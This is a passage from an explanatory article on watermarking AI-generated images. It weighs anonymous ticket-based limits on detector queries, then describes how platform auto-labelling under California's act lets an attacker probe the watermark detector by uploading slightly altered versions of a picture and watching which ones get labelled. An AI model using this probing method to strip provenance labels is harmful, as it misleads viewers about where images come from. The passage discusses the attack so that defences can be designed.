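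Cryptography offers a partial solution. The company could give each account ten digital tickets a day, signed so that it can later check that a ticket is valid and unused but can't tell which account received it. This would enforce the limit without linking anyone to the pictures they check. The company would still need to know who was collecting the tickets, because otherwise one person could open many accounts. It also couldn't tell that the same account had submitted 50 versions of one picture, so it would have to choose between this privacy and monitoring each account.

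### Labels that answer queries

From 1 January 2027, California's act also covers large online platforms. According to the committee's analysis, they must read provenance data that follows widely adopted standards. Metadata often disappears from files, so platforms have reason to check for watermarks too. The EU code encourages companies to make their detectors available inside platforms.

If a platform automatically labels watermarked pictures, every upload is a query to the detector. An attacker can post slightly different versions of a picture from a private account and see which ones get the label. Limiting access to the company's public detector wouldn't stop this, because the attacker doesn't use it. The platform would have to limit repeated uploads or delay the label long enough to slow the attacker down. A delay would also mean that other people see the picture without a label in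 the meantime.
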